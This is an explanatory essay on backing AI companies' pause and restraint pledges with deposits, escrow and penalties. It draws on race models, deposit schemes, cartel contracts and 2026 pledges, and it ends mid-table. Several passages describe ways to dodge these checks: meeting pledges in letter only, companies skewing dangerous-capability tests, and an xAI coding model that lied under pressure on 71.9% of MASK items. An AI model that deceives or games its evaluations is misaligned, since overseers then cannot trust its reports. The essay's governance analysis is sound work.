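# Bonds, escrow and contractual penalties to back pledges among rival AI companies

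## Secured pledges and the unsecured promises AI companies have made

A secured pledge is a promise backed by money or property that the promisor loses if it breaks its word. Tenants leave deposits with landlords, and building contractors buy bonds that pay the client if the work stops. Companies competing to build the most capable AI systems could secure their promises to one another in the same way. In 2026 the heads of several of those companies said publicly that development should slow down. Some promised to admit outside evaluators, and one company said it would expect to hold back if its rivals did. The companies put up no deposit to back these statements, so they risk only their reputations for keeping their word.

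### How a deposit changes a choice

Two households share a well, and each wants to water its lawn during a dry August. Watering is worth €30 to the household that does it but costs the other €50 in water deliveries. If both water, each ends up €20 worse off than if neither had. But each household is €30 better off watering, whatever its neighbour does, so both water. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an unsecured promise not to water doesn't change the payoffs.

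Now suppose each household hands €40 to a friend down the road, who returns it on 1 September unless that household has watered its lawn. Watering is still worth €30 to a household but now costs it €40, so each household does better by keeping its promise and can see that the same is true next door. A household that keeps its promise only goes without its €40 for a month.

The friend has to be reasonably observant. If he notices only half of all breaches, the average loss from watering is €20, which is less than the gain, and the deposit would have to exceed €60 to deter watering. If he is careless, he might also see a lawn that turned green after a wet week and keep the deposit of a household that hadn't watered. The fear of such a false forfeiture could discourage an honest household from signing.

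Any secured pledge has six parts, most of which the well already shows.

| Part | What it is | At the well |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | What each party undertakes to do or refrain from | No watering in August |
| Trigger | The stated fact that counts as a breach and makes the security payable | Well water on the lawn |
| Security | Whatever stands behind the promise | €40 in cash |
| Custodian | The party that holds the security and pays it out | The friend |
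| Adjudicator | The person or body that decides whether a breach occurred | The friend |
| Payee | Whoever receives the forfeited money | Not settled |

If rival AI companies back a pledge with deposits held by a third party, they also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If the third party keeps it, that party profits from finding a breach, and if it goes to a rival company, the rival has a reason to allege one.

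### Schelling and Williamson on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by visibly giving up some of its options, because the other side must then plan around those that remain. He applied this to promises as well as threats. Lawyers count the capacity to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that nobody could sue could hardly borrow or sign a contract, because nobody could enforce its promises.

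Schelling's other example is a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the captive confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The captive benefits from giving the kidnapper this means of hurting him, because it makes his promise of silence believable.

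Oliver Williamson applied the idea to commerce in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier can build a specialised plant that serves one buyer cheaply, but the plant loses its value if the buyer cancels. Without protection, the supplier charges more or builds a less efficient plant that it can also use for other customers. The buyer can solve this by posting what he called a hostage, something of value that the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. If the hostage is worth as much as the investment the supplier would lose, the buyer bears the full cost of cancelling and gets a lower price in return. Requiring a hostage also screens out buyers who expect to cancel, since they will not post one, and deters the others from cancelling after they sign.

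Williamson also saw that the holder of a hostage may contrive a breach in order to keep it. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly and the holder does not. He also looked at reciprocal exposure, in which each side depends on the other's performance. His example was competing oil refiners that supplied each other with petrol in different regions.

Of these cases, the refiners most resemble rival AI companies, but the resemblance is limited. The refiners traded goods, so one that missed a delivery knew roughly how much the other side had lost. AI companies that promise each other to hold back exchange no goods, so they have no invoice from which to work out the loss caused by a breach.

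### A pledge withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an unsecured promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models grew more capable. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

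Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, arguing that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had made the promise to the public in a document it could rewrite, so no rival had a contractual right to object and Anthropic owed no money. The company objected only to pausing alone, and a pledge that binds several rivals at once addresses that objection.

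### What the companies promised from June to December 2026

Four months later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*, argued that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory led and accomplish much less than a joint pause. If developers had systems for verifying that others had stopped, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of the company's own conduct, and it depends on a verification system that did not yet exist.

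Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Their list covers part of the table above but has no security, custodian or payee. They acknowledged that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead. Many breaches would therefore go undetected, and a breach could be worth a great deal to the company that commits it.

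In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that without any assurance, no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had also argued that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, in a petition asking Washington to back an international mechanism for slowing development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

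*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on techtrenches.dev, dismissed the June statement as a conditional pledge that would never take effect, since at least one rival would always refuse. That objection is strong against a promise that depends on every frontier developer agreeing. A contract among three named companies avoids this problem but leaves every other developer free to carry on.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

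1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

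Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, replied the same day that his company would do the same, and wrote the next day that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, who owns another competitor, SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express includes both replies and one from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who backed efforts to develop "the mechanisms to make this more than just talk".

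In these replies, Altman promised a specific act that an outsider could later check, while Musk gave an opinion and did not commit his company to anything. Neither Altman nor Amodei promised to slow down if a rival did the same. Their promises are still useful for secured pledges, because the evaluators, whom ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described as having offices, badges and company laptops, could supply the evidence an adjudicator would need.

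On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it names no penalty. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, concluded that the Accord legally compels none of the signatories to change its behaviour and leaves their commercial incentives as they were. By contrast, any agreement that CFIUS makes with a company to reduce security risks must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A deposit that signatories would lose for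 breaking the Accord would act directly on their commercial incentives.

The signatories have since added dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported these milestones but did not mention any consequence for missing one. The dates make a missed step easier to spot, but they concern audits and controls, so a company could meet all of them while training as fast as it liked.

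Anthropic's latest act of restraint was again unilateral. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He argued that this is a substantial concession because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

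Measures like these are evidence of intent, because they are expensive. But unlike a company that has posted a deposit, one that has already borne these costs would forfeit nothing further by starting the run early. The critic at techtrenches.dev adds that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. He accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors therefore have some protection against a misreported delay, but rivals have no comparable assurance about what the company will do next.

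OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. UA.News compared the two texts and found that they differ mainly on enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to pass legislation that lets regulators block dangerous models, whereas OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

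### The running example

Suppose three rival AI companies sign a contract. For six months, none of them will start a training run above an agreed amount of compute (the total calculation used to train a model) until an outside evaluator has passed its previous model. Each company puts up security, which it gets back after the six months if it has kept the pledge.

The arrangement resembles one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *Coordinated pausing*. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause. The other developers would then hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all would resume once they had dealt with the danger. Under that scheme, work continues until a model fails, whereas the three companies here cannot start a large new run until a model has passed.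 Their duties are also separate, so one company's failed evaluation does not stop the other two.

In the third month, one of the three companies has its chips installed and its data ready, but the evaluator is still testing its last model and expects to need eight more weeks. Starting the next model now would bring it forward by two months, and a few months can be all that separates competitors. The company also doubts that the other two are waiting. If the pledge is unsecured, it weighs the head start against some bad press and the chance that its rivals abandon the pledge too. Security adds the money it would lose if the breach came to light.

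The three companies have yet to settle most of the contract, including what counts as starting a run, how large the security must be, who holds it and who is paid if one of them breaks the pledge. The other two signatories would be obvious claimants, though Felstead notes that the risks at issue fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.

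## Whether deposits and fines keep rivals to an agreement

The AI companies have put up no deposits, so evidence on whether deposits would make them keep a pledge must come from elsewhere. Game theorists have modelled technology races in which a company is penalised for breaking a safety agreement. Economists have worked out when a refundable deposit makes people contribute to a common good. Legal cartels' contracts also provide evidence, because their members promised one another restraint even though each could gain by breaking the promise.

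### Two companies in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies competing to dominate a market through AI. In each round of development, a company plays either SAFE, following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them. Playing SAFE costs c and moves the company forward at speed 1, while playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. In every round, the companies also share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds.

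| Company's choice | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −c + b/2 | −c + b/(s + 1) |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The race takes W rounds on average. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, which the two companies share if they finish together. A company that ignores precautions throughout faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

In their main example, Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. If the probability of disaster is one half, their formulas give these average payoffs per round, with the prize included:

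| Company's choice | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Always UNSAFE | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two companies do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. But each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. An unsafe company reaches the prize in two-thirds of the time a safe one takes and leaves a safe rival with a small share of the market.

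For s = 1.5, individual and collective interests conflict when the probability of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.33 and 0.78. Below that range, both companies gain from taking the risk. Above it, the danger is high enough to make each company careful.

Near the top of the range, companies race mostly because they don't trust each other. At a probability of 0.7, a company facing a safe rival earns 51 by staying safe and only about 46 by racing, so it would keep a pledge if it believed its rival would too. It races because it would earn almost nothing if it stayed safe and its rival did not. A deposit could help in this case by reassuring each company that the other will keep the pledge. At a probability of 0.5, the deposit would also have to outweigh the gain from cheating.

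In this model, threatening to abandon the pledge if a rival does so first is not enough to keep the rival to it. In an earlier paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added a company that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. That strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but here it did not make safe conduct any more common, probably because a one-round lead can win the whole prize and copying the rival afterwards does not win it back.

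### Signing before the race starts

In the 2021 model, two companies can commit to playing SAFE before they begin. The agreement takes effect only if both commit. Each company follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the rival also commits, otherwise UNSAFE; never punishes |
| PS | Yes | The same as AS-in, but punishes a rival that commits and then plays UNSAFE |
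| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE |

The penalty for cheating is a loss of speed rather than money. In one version of the model, the rival imposes the penalty and gives up some of its own speed to do so. In the other, an outside institution imposes it without slowing the rival, and the PS strategy drops out. A penalty of 1 slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful company. A rival that loses 0.3 by punishing continues at 0.7, and one that loses 1 stops.

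Han and colleagues calculated which strategies last in a population of 100 companies that compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better. A company with payoff f₁ adopts the strategy of one with payoff f₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. The method shows which strategies would spread through an industry over many races, but it is a poor guide to what one board would decide about one training run.

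When companies cannot make commitments, any unsafe company can be punished. Punishment that is effective and takes few resources then suppresses risk-taking even at disaster probabilities below 0.33, where both companies would gain from taking the risk. If punishing takes many resources, companies remain unsafe across much of the range between 0.33 and 0.78.

Letting companies commit improves both results. At low disaster probabilities, companies that openly take risks (AU-out) prevail, and nobody punishes them because they promised nothing. Companies that commit and punish (PS) prevail in the lower part of the conflict range, and companies that are careful without committing (AS-out) prevail above that. At a disaster probability of 0.6, commitments make unsafe conduct rarer for most strengths of penalty. An outside institution achieves much the same, although halving its penalty from 1 to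 0.5 weakens the effect in the conflict range.

Commitment works here partly because PS companies race against any rival that refuses to commit, so a company that stays out has no careful competitor to exploit. Anthropic's June statement included a similar condition. The penalty also matters, because some companies commit and then cheat when punishing is expensive. Han and colleagues conclude that signatories need an effective way to punish violators.

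In some ways, pledges are easier to enforce in the model than they are likely to be in the AI industry. A rival always sees an unsafe round and can respond in the next one. The penalty also takes away the advantage the cheat sought, whereas a company that forfeits cash keeps its head start. In the worked example, racing against a safe rival brings in about 25 more per round than staying safe, while the whole market in that round is worth 4, so a fine based on current sales would hardly offset the gain. Computing capacity posted as security would work more like the model's penalty, because a company that lost it would also lose speed.

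In another respect, the model understates the case for restraint. A disaster in the model hurts only the company that took the risk, but Felstead points out that much of the danger from AI would fall on outsiders. Restraint could therefore be worthwhile at probabilities well below 0.33, which somewhat weakens the paper's warning about over-regulation.

The race also has only two players. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players, but they left agreements among several companies to future work. With three companies, it matters a great deal whether two of them go ahead with an agreement when the third refuses.

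### Getting every rival to pay in

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for groups with no authority above them, such as countries negotiating a climate treaty. Each member first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral body. If everyone pays, the members decide whether to contribute to the common good, and those who contribute their full share get their deposits back. If anyone fails to pay, the body returns all the deposits and there is no agreement. The published version (2009), *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, has the same two stages.

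Suppose that holding back for six months costs each of the three AI companies €60 million, and that each company's restraint is worth €30 million to each of the three, including itself, because it makes an accident less likely. If all three hold back, each ends up €30 million better off. But a company that starts its run while the other two wait bears no cost and still gains €60 million from their restraint. Without deposits, all three start and none gains anything.

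The deposit must exceed (a − b)c, where a is what one unit of restraint costs a company, b is what that company itself gains from the unit, and c is the number of units it has promised. With these figures, the threshold is €30 million. Once all three companies have deposited more than that, each does better by keeping its promise, whatever the others do.

This settles how to deter a breach, but the companies must also be willing to join. If two of them could go ahead alone, they would only break even, while the third would gain €60 million by staying out, more than the €30 million it would gain by joining. The rule that all three must pay removes this temptation, because the agreement fails if any company refuses, and that company then gains nothing.

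Even with this rule, the scheme can fail before it starts. A company that expects another to refuse gains nothing by paying, because its deposit will not save the agreement. If all three think this way, nobody pays. An administration fee makes this more likely. Gerber and Wichardt looked at a custodian that keeps a small part of every deposit, including those it returns because somebody refused. A company that pays while another refuses then loses the fee, which leaves only two stable outcomes, one where everyone pays and one where nobody does. The three companies could avoid this by letting the custodian charge its fee only after all the deposits have arrived.

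Some members may also be unable to afford the deposit. A company has to fund both the deposit and the cost of restraint at the same time, which in the example comes to more than €90 million. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious target into monthly or yearly steps, with the neutral body returning the deposits after each step so that members can reuse them. This approach suits emissions better than training runs. A month of lower emissions is worth something by itself. But a company that starts a large training run in the third month gains most of its advantage at once, so a deposit for one month would have to be almost as large as a deposit for all six.

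The scheme is attractive partly because the neutral body already holds the money, so it never has to collect a fine and only has to resist demands to give the money back. Gerber and Wichardt add that the group can leave each member to prove that it contributed. This would be harder for AI companies, which would have to prove that they had not started a training run.

All of this is theory, and experiments support it only indirectly. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, cited by Gerber and Wichardt, participants could choose between a group with penalties and a group without. They learned to choose the group with penalties, where most of them contributed fully and punished those who did not. Cherry and McEvoy's 2013 experiment is more relevant because it concerned enforcing environmental agreements without strong institutions. Han and colleagues list it among experiments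 in which commitments promoted cooperation. But people in a laboratory usually play for small sums and can see what the others contributed, so neither study shows that a deposit would restrain a company with a chance to overtake its rivals.

### Penalties in the contracts of cartels

Cartels provide evidence of how real companies keep or break agreements with rivals when a lot of money is at stake. Their members promise to limit output or keep prices up, and each could profit by secretly breaking that promise. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels from many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many broke up in less than one and some survived for decades.

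In the standard theory, cartels hold together because cheating now costs profits later. A firm that undercuts its partners takes the whole industry's profit once, then loses its share. With three equal firms and no fixed end to the cartel, cheating does not pay as long as each firm values the next period's profit at two-thirds or more of today's. A six-month pledge between AI companies lacks this deterrent. Holding back does not raise their income the way higher prices raise a cartel's, and a company that wins the race may have little to fear from its rivals afterwards. Deposits or fines would have to supply the missing deterrent.

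Austria's cartel contracts show how companies write penalties when the law lets them. Most cartels were legal there until the country joined the European Union in 1995, but they had to register their contracts with a court. Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2017), in *Registered cartels in Austria*, examined 80 contracts between competitors. Almost three-quarters specified a punishment for breach. Sixty-four of the 80 contracts provided for an arbitration panel, and 28 for an independent auditor to investigate. Members could enforce the fines through arbitration or in court, though a judge could reduce them. Unlike a deposit, which a custodian holds from the start, such a fine has to be collected after the breach.

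The contracts relied most on explicit punishment where members could easily cheat in secret. Agreements on payment terms, which aimed to prevent hidden discounts, made the most use of it. Agreements that gave each firm its own products, customers or territory hardly mentioned punishment, probably because a firm soon notices when a rival takes its customers. A limit on training compute is more like a ban on hidden discounts, since a company can secretly exceed it inside its own data centres.

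Finnish cartels also worried about members breaking their agreements. *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2013) sorts the clauses in the contracts of 109 legal manufacturing cartels into 18 types. A third of the types concern raising profits, and the rest deal with instability.

These contracts are good evidence that companies thought penalties were worth having, but it is harder to tell whether the penalties worked. The Austrian contracts lasted about 14 years on average, but a joint commission of business, labour and farming bodies also approved price increases, which helped firms coordinate. Fink and colleagues warn that the cartels may not have done what their contracts said.

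Some cartels managed without penalties. One German steel cartel's original agreement had none for cheating, and cheating seems not to have been a problem. Producers and customers each had a central organisation, so the producers had very good information about sales. Levenstein and Suslow found that the successful cartels they reviewed much preferred monitoring to punishment. The usual punishment was a price war, which hurts every member and can break out when nobody has cheated, because firms that see prices fall may mistake a drop in demand for a secret discount. Innocent members are then harmed much as they would be if their deposits were wrongly forfeited.

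*International Cartels*, Levenstein and Suslow's review of 41 more recent cartels, describes what these cartels did instead. Citric acid producers exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that had exceeded its quota by the end of the year had to buy from one that had fallen short. The cartonboard cartel could order a producer that sold too much to shut its factory for a time, a penalty much like the loss of speed in the race model. The cartel's members sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss trust company, which returned only the totals.

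Most of these cartels were illegal and are known because the authorities caught them, so they may not be typical. They also had an advantage over AI companies because they could correct excess sales the following year. An AI company cannot return what it has learned from a training run, although an order to leave its chips idle for some months would cancel part of its head start.

According to Levenstein and Suslow, cartels failed most often because of competition from new entrants and disputes over the terms, rather than cheating. In the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, Archer Daniels Midland entered with a new technology, demanded a third of world sales and fought a price war until its Japanese competitors gave way. Unstable markets made such disputes more likely. In *Cartel contract duration* (2005), Suslow studied legal cartels between the world wars and found that uncertain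 demand did more to break them up than the structure of the industry or of the cartel.

AI companies would face similar pressures in a market that changes faster than most. Six months leaves little time for a new competitor to appear, but developers that never signed are already training models. A company that pulls ahead during the pledge may also want a higher compute limit, and a deposit secures only the terms the parties signed. Cartels that agreed on prices and output but not on investment sometimes ended up with too much capacity. Similarly, companies that limit only their training runs could spend the six months buying chips for later runs.

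Austrian law also forbade penalties for leaving a cartel and capped the notice period at six months. A similar right of exit would defeat the AI companies' pledge, because a company could withdraw, take back its deposit and start its training run.

### Whether companies would treat a fine as a price

There is some evidence that a fine can make breaches more common. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those six centres rose to about twice their earlier rate and did not fall after the centres abolished the fine.

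One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting and now saw the extra time as a service they could buy. Another is that they had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequence was less serious than they might have feared.

The first explanation applies to companies only in part. A board that already weighs gains against losses has less guilt for a fine to remove, but it still answers to employees, investors and the public. If it can say that it honoured the contract by paying the agreed sum, a breach may damage its reputation less than breaking an unsecured promise would. The second explanation fits companies better. Nobody knows how rivals, staff or governments would react if an AI company broke its word, and a contract that made a fixed payment the only consequence would remove much of that uncertainty. The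 race model captures neither effect, because its companies respond only to payoffs.

The Haifa fine was small enough for parents to pay it regularly, but a deposit larger than the gain from breach would deter a company that weighs gains against losses, even if it weakened the company's sense of obligation. A token deposit might weaken the three companies' reasons for keeping their word without replacing them with a large enough penalty. The companies could reduce this risk by stating that a company in breach loses its deposit and must still stop the run.

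The Haifa parents also kept coming late after the fine ended. If the three companies let their security lapse after six months and go back to promises alone, those promises may restrain them less than before.

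## Writing a promise whose breach can be proved

Even a very large deposit won't deter a company from breaking its pledge if no outsider can tell that it did. The custodian of the deposit needs a trigger for forfeiture that it can confirm without relying on the company or its rivals. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A vague trigger weakens that confidence, because a company that means to cheat can expect to argue its way out of the penalty. It also puts off honest companies, which could lose their money over a point of interpretation.

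### What an outsider can observe

The companies could secure several kinds of promise, but some breaches are much easier to see than others.

| Promise | What someone must observe | Who can observe it | How a company could comply in letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit evaluators | Whether they get the access the contract lists | The evaluators | Give them badges but keep them from important meetings and models |
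| Publish test results | A report on a stated model by a stated date | Anyone | Publish late, or test an older version |
| Delay a release | The day customers can first use the model | Customers, then everyone | Supply selected customers and call it a trial |
| Limit training compute | Total computation at every site | Evaluators with logs, cloud and power suppliers | Split one run into several, or move work to an uncounted stage |
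| Limit the use of AI in AI research | How much of the work AI does | Staff and embedded evaluators | Have an employee approve the AI's work and count it as human |

A promise to publish test results is easy to check if it sets a deadline. On 17 July, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described a model that was already in use. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which contains the company's test results, is dated 20 August. That delay would not have breached a promise to publish with no deadline.

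The promise also has to identify the model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance, but it cited its evaluations of the older model and said it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. A contract could prevent such a dispute by identifying each model with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do.

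"Release" needs a definition too. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows for limiting a model's full functions to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Under a loosely worded pledge, a company could earn money from such customers while the model was officially delayed. A delay also has to be measured from a date already on record, and Anthropic's six-week postponement of training had no such starting date.

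The contract can define evaluators' access as a list of specific acts that can be checked. Alaga and Schuett suggest giving a third party the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. If the company must answer each request within three working days, the evaluators can keep a dated list of refusals.

Training compute is harder to see from outside, but it is a physical quantity that depends on chips, electricity and time. AI's share of research depends much more on definitions. xAI said it might publish the percentage of its code, or of proposed code changes, that its models generate. But a company whose models write 90% of its code while people choose every experiment may have automated less research than one whose models write 50% and run experiments themselves. A narrower promise would be easier to check, for example that no AI system starts a training job above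 a set size without a named employee's approval. Logs would record each approval, although the company would still meet the wording of the promise if that employee approved every job without reading the request.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

On 20 August 2025, xAI set a limit for deploying its models, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. This is the share of questions on which the model held a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicted it.

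According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But xAI did not mention the limit in the card. It wrote that the result posed no "serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though elsewhere in the card it acknowledged that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model.

The framework contained a possible excuse, because it said that for a particular "type of release" the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI did not invoke this passage in the card, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coding model. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* called the release a violation. If xAI had posted a deposit, it could have argued that its policy let it weigh the benefits, and an adjudicator would have had little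 basis for deciding. xAI kept both the limit and the exception in the December 2025 version.

OpenAI has also relied on unclear wording. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

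A numerical limit must also specify the model's settings during the test. Microsoft's catalogue entry for another xAI model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off, so the same model meets xAI's limit in one setting and exceeds it in the other. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, a deposit tied to MASK would do little to guard against that risk, however precisely the limit was worded.

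Outsiders could see the discrepancy only because xAI ran the test and published the result. With a deposit at stake, a company would have a stronger reason to avoid the test or choose a favourable setting. Anthropic faced similar pressure under its old policy, which could have required it to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. The evaluator, rather than the company, should therefore run the test for a secured pledge.

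### "Should" and "shall"

The White House Accord has no numerical limits. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Connor Martin, the former CFIUS negotiator, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove them false. He prefers "will" or "shall". The companies used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards.

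Martin's criticism needs some qualification, because the companies state in the closing lines, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, that they are "committed to doing this". That wording is closer to a promise, but stronger verbs alone would not make the pledge enforceable. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes a governance specialist who notes that the Accord does not define "robust internal controls". The Accord also has no standard for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, and no requirement to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company could therefore ask an auditor a narrow question, keep the answer private and still claim to have honoured the Accord.

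US foreign-investment security agreements, by contrast, must be verifiable and enforceable. CFIUS lists typical terms such as keeping records, reporting incidents, certifying compliance periodically and admitting third-party monitors. These duties produce documents, so a missing document can itself prove a breach. In 2018 CFIUS fined a company $1 million for repeated breaches that included failing to establish required security policies and provide adequate reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New CFIUS Enforcement Guidelines Signal Expanded Compliance Focus*.

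By 2022, CFIUS had disclosed only two penalties in its 47-year history. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), however, it entered 2025 with greater power to penalise companies and had shown that it was willing to impose substantial penalties. Rival companies lack such government powers, but they can copy CFIUS's drafting style. The Accord asks each company to "partner with" an external auditor. In a secured pledge, this could become: "By 31 March the Company shall give the Auditor the records listed in Schedule 1. By 30 June the Auditor shall deliver a signed report answering the questions in Schedule 2." Anyone with the contract could then identify a missed step by its deadline.

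### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has a more difficult trigger, the discovery that a model has a dangerous capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails its evaluation, the developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers take the same precautions once they learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a third party. The first developer then isolates the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer. Work resumes when developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

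They describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause.

| Version | Why developers pause | Place for a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | None, because there is no contract |
| Collective agreement | They promised one another | Yes, if the agreement defines failing and pausing |
| Shared auditor | They agreed to pause if any model that the auditor tests fails | Yes, with the auditor's finding as part of the trigger |
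| Legal requirement | The law obliges them | As a supplement to official penalties |

The three companies' pledge combines the collective agreement with an outside evaluator. Alaga and Schuett don't specify what result counts as a failure or which models are "similar", and either gap could lead to a dispute over a deposit. The three companies can avoid having to decide which models are similar by tying each company's duty to its own previous model.

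The companies must decide what counts as a pass, but they can do so before any money is at stake. Without judging whether the previous model is dangerous, the custodian can check whether the evaluator has signed a certificate for it. Relying on the certificate gives the evaluator a great deal of power, so the contract should list the tests in advance.

### A trigger for the three companies

Suppose the companies set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training. The main clauses could read as follows.

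| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
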